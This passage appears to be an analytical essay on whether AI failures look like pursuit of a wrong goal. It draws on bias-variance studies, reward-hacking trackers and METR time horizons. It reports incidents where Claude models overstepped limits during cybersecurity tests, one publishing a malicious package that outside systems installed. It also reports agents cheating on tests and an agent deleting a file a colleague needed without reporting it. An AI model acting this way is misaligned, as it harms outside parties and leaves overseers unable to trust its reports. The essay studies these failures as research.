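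Accepting only algorithms with a good worst case would have meant rejecting this one. Likewise, if people can tolerate 10 units of harm in the two-action example, a bound of 100 rules out every design that leaves action B available, including the agent at temperature 5 and the ideal agent. The same problem occurs in practice. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) criticizes an earlier method of preventing over-optimization for rejecting better answers because they are slightly unusual. With the paper's own milder penalty, accuracy on school mathematics problems kept improving as the number of samples grew, whereas with ordinary best-of-n sampling it rose and then fell. Similarly, most encryption relies on attackers having limited computing power, because a one-time pad, which is secure without that assumption, needs a key as long as everything it will encrypt.

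The defenders' best reply is that the simplex algorithm is rarely given a bad problem because nobody searches for one, whereas an optimizer searches for the cases in which a flawed score is too high. In the three-answer example, the hack makes up 2% of the model's answers but is selected 87% of the time from 100 samples, so average performance before optimization is a poor guide to performance afterwards.

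Quintin Pope disputes the comparison with security in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, arguing that machine learning faces no adversary of that kind during training and that raising children is a better analogy. He is right that a network in training need not be plotting against anyone, but selecting for the score is enough to favor the hack in the example. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* describes the deeper part of security work as defending against mistakes in one's own assumptions, which is worth doing whether or not an enemy exists.

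Yudkowsky also proposes the test as a way to find bugs, which is a more modest aim than guaranteeing that anything weaker is safe. A design can pass by shutting itself down when something strange happens. Yudkowsky calls the test the first line of defence and wants a second line, such as a metal cage that blocks radio signals, based on realistic estimates of the AI's power. Finding bugs is a good reason to apply the test, but passing it leaves open how the design behaves when the AI is weaker or misinformed.

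### What makes a bound valid

A result about an ideal optimizer limits the harm from weaker systems in any of these cases:

- The result covers every policy open to the system, whatever its goals.
- The ideal agent's goal is the harm itself, as with a codebreaker, and weaker systems have no options that it lacks.
- Someone has shown that harm only rises with optimization, all the way from the actual system to the ideal one.

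The list of options has to be complete in each case. In the 1940s Soviet agencies reused pages of one-time pads, and American codebreakers read some of the messages. Shannon's proof that one-time pads are secure was correct, but it applied only to keys used once.

Best-of-n sampling shows how much a worst-case bound depends on the class of optimizers it covers. Suppose a model writes a disastrous answer once in a million tries, and another system picks one of six answers for release. The disastrous answer can be released only if it is among the six, so its probability is at most six in a million, even if the system that picks is malicious, irrational or misinformed. By Gao and colleagues' measure, picking the highest-scoring of six answers uses a KL divergence of just under 1. But a rule that only limits the divergence to 1 would also allow a policy that writes the disastrous answer about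 9.5% of the time. Both bounds are valid, but the first is about 16,000 times tighter because it requires the system to choose from six sampled answers. It applies to each released answer separately, so over a million releases it still allows six disasters on average.

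## Whether AI failures look like pursuit of a wrong goal

The worst-case defence concerns systems that competently pursue a wrong goal, but existing systems may not fail that way. Suppose a delivery robot leaves a parcel at the wrong depot. It might be an ideal maximizer of a wrong goal, such as a score that counts parcels dropped anywhere, or a mistaken optimizer with the right goal and a faulty map. It might also be an inconsistent system, whose behavior fits no single goal. One error isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so we would have to repeat the job and correct the map.

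| Description | After repeating the job | After correcting the map |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal maximizer of a wrong goal | Wrong depot again | Still the wrong depot |
| Mistaken optimizer | Wrong depot again | Right depot |
| Inconsistent system | Various depots | No reliable change |

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied what happens when language models repeat a job. The research came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They ran each model many times on the same question and split its average error into two parts:

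$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}, \qquad \text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum \text{Variance}}{\sum \text{Error}}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance, so a model with an error-incoherence of 0 makes the same mistake on every run.

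Software tests show how the measure works. Score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and suppose a model fails a certain test in a share p of its runs. Its average score is 1 − p, which falls short of perfect by p, so

$$\text{Bias}^2 = p^2, \qquad \text{Variance} = p(1-p), \qquad \text{Error} = p$$

Error-incoherence on that test is therefore 1 − p. A model that fails 80% of the time scores 20%, and one that fails 5% of the time scores 95%. The better model counts as more incoherent because its failures are exceptions to what it usually does. A model that tossed a coin on every test would score 50%, so it would count as less incoherent than the model that fails 5% of the time.

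Over several tests, error-incoherence is 1 − Σp²/Σp, so it depends on how the failures are spread across the tests. Here are three models that each take ten tests.

| Model | Pattern of failures | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always fails four tests, never fails the rest | 40% | 0% |
| B | Fails each test 10% of the time | 10% | 90% |
| C | Always fails one test, never fails the rest | 10% | 0% |

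Model B makes a quarter as many errors as Model A but is far more incoherent. Models B and C are equally accurate but have very different incoherence scores.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), 500 programming problems with software tests (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They took at least 30 samples per question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they used ten sets of example questions in the prompt and ran each set three times. The Claude and OpenAI models could give a probability for every answer, so they didn't have to guess when unsure. For multiple-choice questions, the main results use Kullback–Leibler divergence instead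 of squared distance, but other versions of the split gave similar results.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

The clearest result is that the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every sample when asked a question about being disconnected.

Because harder questions take longer, Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer half had similar accuracy but much higher error-incoherence. On programming problems, this means the longer runs had about as many failures, but the failures were spread more evenly across the tests.

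Longer reasoning alone doesn't seem to make errors more incoherent. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suspect that a larger budget gives a model more chance to detect and correct its mistakes.

The results on model size are mixed. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster. In a survey, five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence.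 The more intelligent entities tended to get lower coherence ranks, but this is evidence about the raters' impressions more than about the entities.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They still worry about flawed training objectives, because a model that learns one perfectly will have no variance, and all its remaining error will be bias. Their tasks had clear right answers, so the results provide little evidence about that danger.

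The distinction between bias and variance is useful in practice because averaging reduces variance. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias didn't change. If squared bias is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, averaging 30 answers cuts the total error from 0.4 to 0.11. But averaging doesn't work for actions an agent can't undo, such as deleting a file.

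### Objections to the measure

The forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this kind of incoherence has little to do with whether a system pursues a goal. A model with a tiny bias and a slightly larger variance would count as highly incoherent even though it did almost exactly what it aimed to do, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

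Suppose the delivery robot picks at random on each trip between a depot 10 kilometres east of the right one and another 10 kilometres west, then drives there without a wrong turn. Its average destination is exactly right, so its bias is zero and its error-incoherence is 100%, although it pursues a wrong goal perfectly on every trip. A second robot has jammed steering and always ends up in the same ditch. Its error-incoherence is 0%, although it isn't pursuing any goal. A commenter on the post also notes that the best strategy in some games is to randomize, so a perfect player would look inconsistent.

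The post also disputes the emphasis on model size. It argues that error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew in most experiments that compared model sizes. For Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell in four of five groups of general-knowledge questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. The post gives little weight to the small imitation networks because the smallest ones missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they had a different aim. This is a fair objection to treating their bias as a model of misalignment.

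A higher failure rate doesn't imply higher error-incoherence. Under the formula for software tests, if the failure rate on a test rises from 10% to 40%, error-incoherence falls from 90% to 60%. This answers another commenter, who thinks the length result is trivial because harder tasks produce more mistakes and mistakes are variance. A subtler version of the objection is harder to rebut. A short argument may make only one answer to a question look plausible, while longer arguments may support several. Answers from long runs would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering. The comparison within questions doesn't exclude this, so the correlation with length is solid but its cause is uncertain.

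A member of the research team replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more exact. The study measured how consistent a model's errors are across samples, not how few errors it makes or whether the errors within a single run are related. The revised paper and blog post use the term "error-incoherence". In the blog post, Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between error-incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent. They still maintain that errors become less consistent with length in every task and model they tried, and that making models larger doesn't reliably reverse this. They still think the results are a reason to worry relatively more about reward hacking.

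One commenter who defended the paper gave a better argument for its relevance. A capable system with one wrong goal should fail the same way each time, so scattered failures are evidence against such a goal. The commenter thought this was extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI. Checking whether failures are scattered would also not detect a system that behaved well during tests to hide its goal. For the 2025 models on these tasks, "inconsistent system" is the best of the three descriptions, provided it refers only to differences between runs.

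### Models that entered real systems

A single run can do harm on its own, so consistency within a run matters too. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the real internet. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

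In July, Anthropic said that the models seemed to believe they were attacking a simulation. By September, it had concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they were reckless in pursuing the task. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and fifteen outside systems installed it. When separate copies of Mythos 5 looked at the outputs from that run one at a time, they judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognized only about 1% as signs of the real internet.

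The mistaken belief that its target wasn't real doesn't fully explain what Mythos 5 did, although the model at first looked like an optimizer acting on that mistake. Anthropic tested this explanation by restarting the model from points in the middle of the run and changing the evidence. At one of these points, when the signs of a real network were stronger, the model noted that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. The share of reruns in which it went on acting outside the test environment stayed at about 45%.

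An ideal maximizer with no concern for outsiders doesn't fit the model's behavior either. A plain statement that the target was a live system on the public internet always stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route, though in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it. A maximizer with a little concern for outsiders might behave this way, continuing while harm was only possible and stopping once it was certain. But that would not explain the model's response to a reminder to leave systems outside the task alone.

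| Model's own turns since the reminder | Reruns in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

An ideal agent's goals don't depend on how recently someone repeated them, but Anthropic suspects a momentum effect in which a model's recent activity outweighs an instruction.

Mythos 5 was also fairly consistent between runs. In a simulated version of the incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Treating each harmful run as a failed test gives an error-incoherence of 20% for Mythos 5 and 70% for the newer models. By this measure, Mythos 5's errors were mostly bias, yet Anthropic found no sign that it had a goal beyond the assigned task. It is better described as an optimizer of that task that tended to err toward continuing and respected limits less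 as it worked.

The other two incidents that Anthropic studied closely look more like mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. It was much less likely to proceed when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. An internal research model examined its surroundings and wrongly concluded that it was in a replica of the whole internet. It stopped when it discovered the error, as a mistaken optimizer with decent goals would. But the model carried on in most reruns, so the first run alone would have given too favorable a picture.

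In one of these incidents, Mythos 5 briefly tried to obtain money as a step towards its task, which is the kind of behavior that instrumental convergence predicts. An agent can therefore seek resources without being close to an ideal maximizer. None of the models that Anthropic assessed tried to hide what it had done or to work with other agents.

Most of the reruns began partway through a transcript, so some of the bad behavior in them may just have continued what came before. Running the task many times from the start, with accurate information about the network in half of the runs, would better distinguish false beliefs from recklessness.

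### How often agents cheat

Reward hacking is the most likely place to find a consistent wrong goal, because the agent gets the score without doing the work. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to track the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

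An ideal score maximizer would cheat whenever cheating was the best way to raise its score. A cheating rate of 0.8% doesn't look like that behavior, unless the model recognizes tests and behaves differently elsewhere. The range of rates also shows that an agent can be capable without cheating often.

An average cheating rate can't show whether a model has a wrong goal. A rate of 8% could come from a model that always cheats in two scenarios and never in the other 23. Its error-incoherence would be 0%, and researchers would look for what those two scenarios reward or what the model misunderstands about them. A model that cheats in 8% of runs in every scenario would have the same average, but its error-incoherence would be 92% and its cheating would look more like occasional lapses. Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times, so a breakdown by variant would help distinguish these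 cases.

Cheating also depends heavily on what an agent has just seen. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When agents were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with no record of anyone else's work, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those whose earlier record had been empty.

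Most agents copied cheats labeled "rejected" as well as cheats that had worked. An optimizer trying to get its work accepted would have good reason to copy the successful cheats but much less reason to copy the rejected ones. Imitation explains the copying of rejected cheats better than a goal of getting work accepted does, whether or not the agents' beliefs were accurate.

Reports from users suggest that cheating is only a small part of what goes wrong. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. Its classifier labelled 43% of them as overeagerness and 6% as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and users can't complain about a cheat they haven't noticed, so the true share of cheating could be higher. An overeager agent is more like Mythos 5 than like a system with a secret aim, because it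 goes too far with a goal that someone gave it.

### Success on long tasks

If variance builds up as an agent works, long tasks should be especially difficult. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that researchers time skilled people on many tasks, then fit a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

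Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) estimated the time horizon of leading models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes. They found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities needed for AI research were still growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

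The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 20 hours could then be anywhere from about 9 to 46 hours.

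To complete a long task, a system must keep many steps directed at one end and correct errors before they spoil the result. "Inconsistent system" is therefore a poor description of how current models work when they succeed. Hägele and colleagues studied models that could complete only much shorter tasks, so someone needs to repeat their measurements on current ones.

Even so, success half the time is far from ideal. If a model had the same chance of a fatal error in every hour of a task, a 20-hour horizon would imply a risk of about 3.4% per hour. It would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about 17 minutes or less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

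Like Gray Swan's average, the 50% figure does not distinguish consistent failures from inconsistent ones. On tasks as long as its horizon, a model might fail the same half every time, which gives an error-incoherence of 0%, or fail each task half the time, which gives 50%. Results for each task over repeated runs would show which pattern holds.

Competence also varies with the kind of task. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An ideal maximizer with a reason to do these tasks well would not have these gaps in competence. The growing horizons are consistent with a capable but fallible optimizer of whatever task it receives, but they don't show that it has a lasting goal of its own.

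### Separating a wrong goal from a mistake

Researchers could run a more direct experiment with three versions of Gray Swan's deleted-file scenario: the original, one that clearly states that a colleague is still using the file, and one that omits this statement but gives no credit for the space the file took up. An agent that stopped deleting the file when told about the colleague had probably deleted it by mistake. An agent that ignored the colleague but stopped when deletion no longer earned credit was probably pursuing the score. If the deletions didn't depend on either change, neither explanation would fit.

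Five runs of each version would not be enough. An agent that deletes the file 10% of the time has a 59% chance of never doing so in five runs, but only a 4% chance in 30 runs.

The ideal maximizer in theories of AI risk has the same goal in every situation, so pursuing a wrong goal in one scenario would not be enough for a model to match it. Mazeika and colleagues found that large models' stated choices fit a single ranking of outcomes quite well. If that ranking is a real goal, a model's mistakes on long tasks should also tend to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly.
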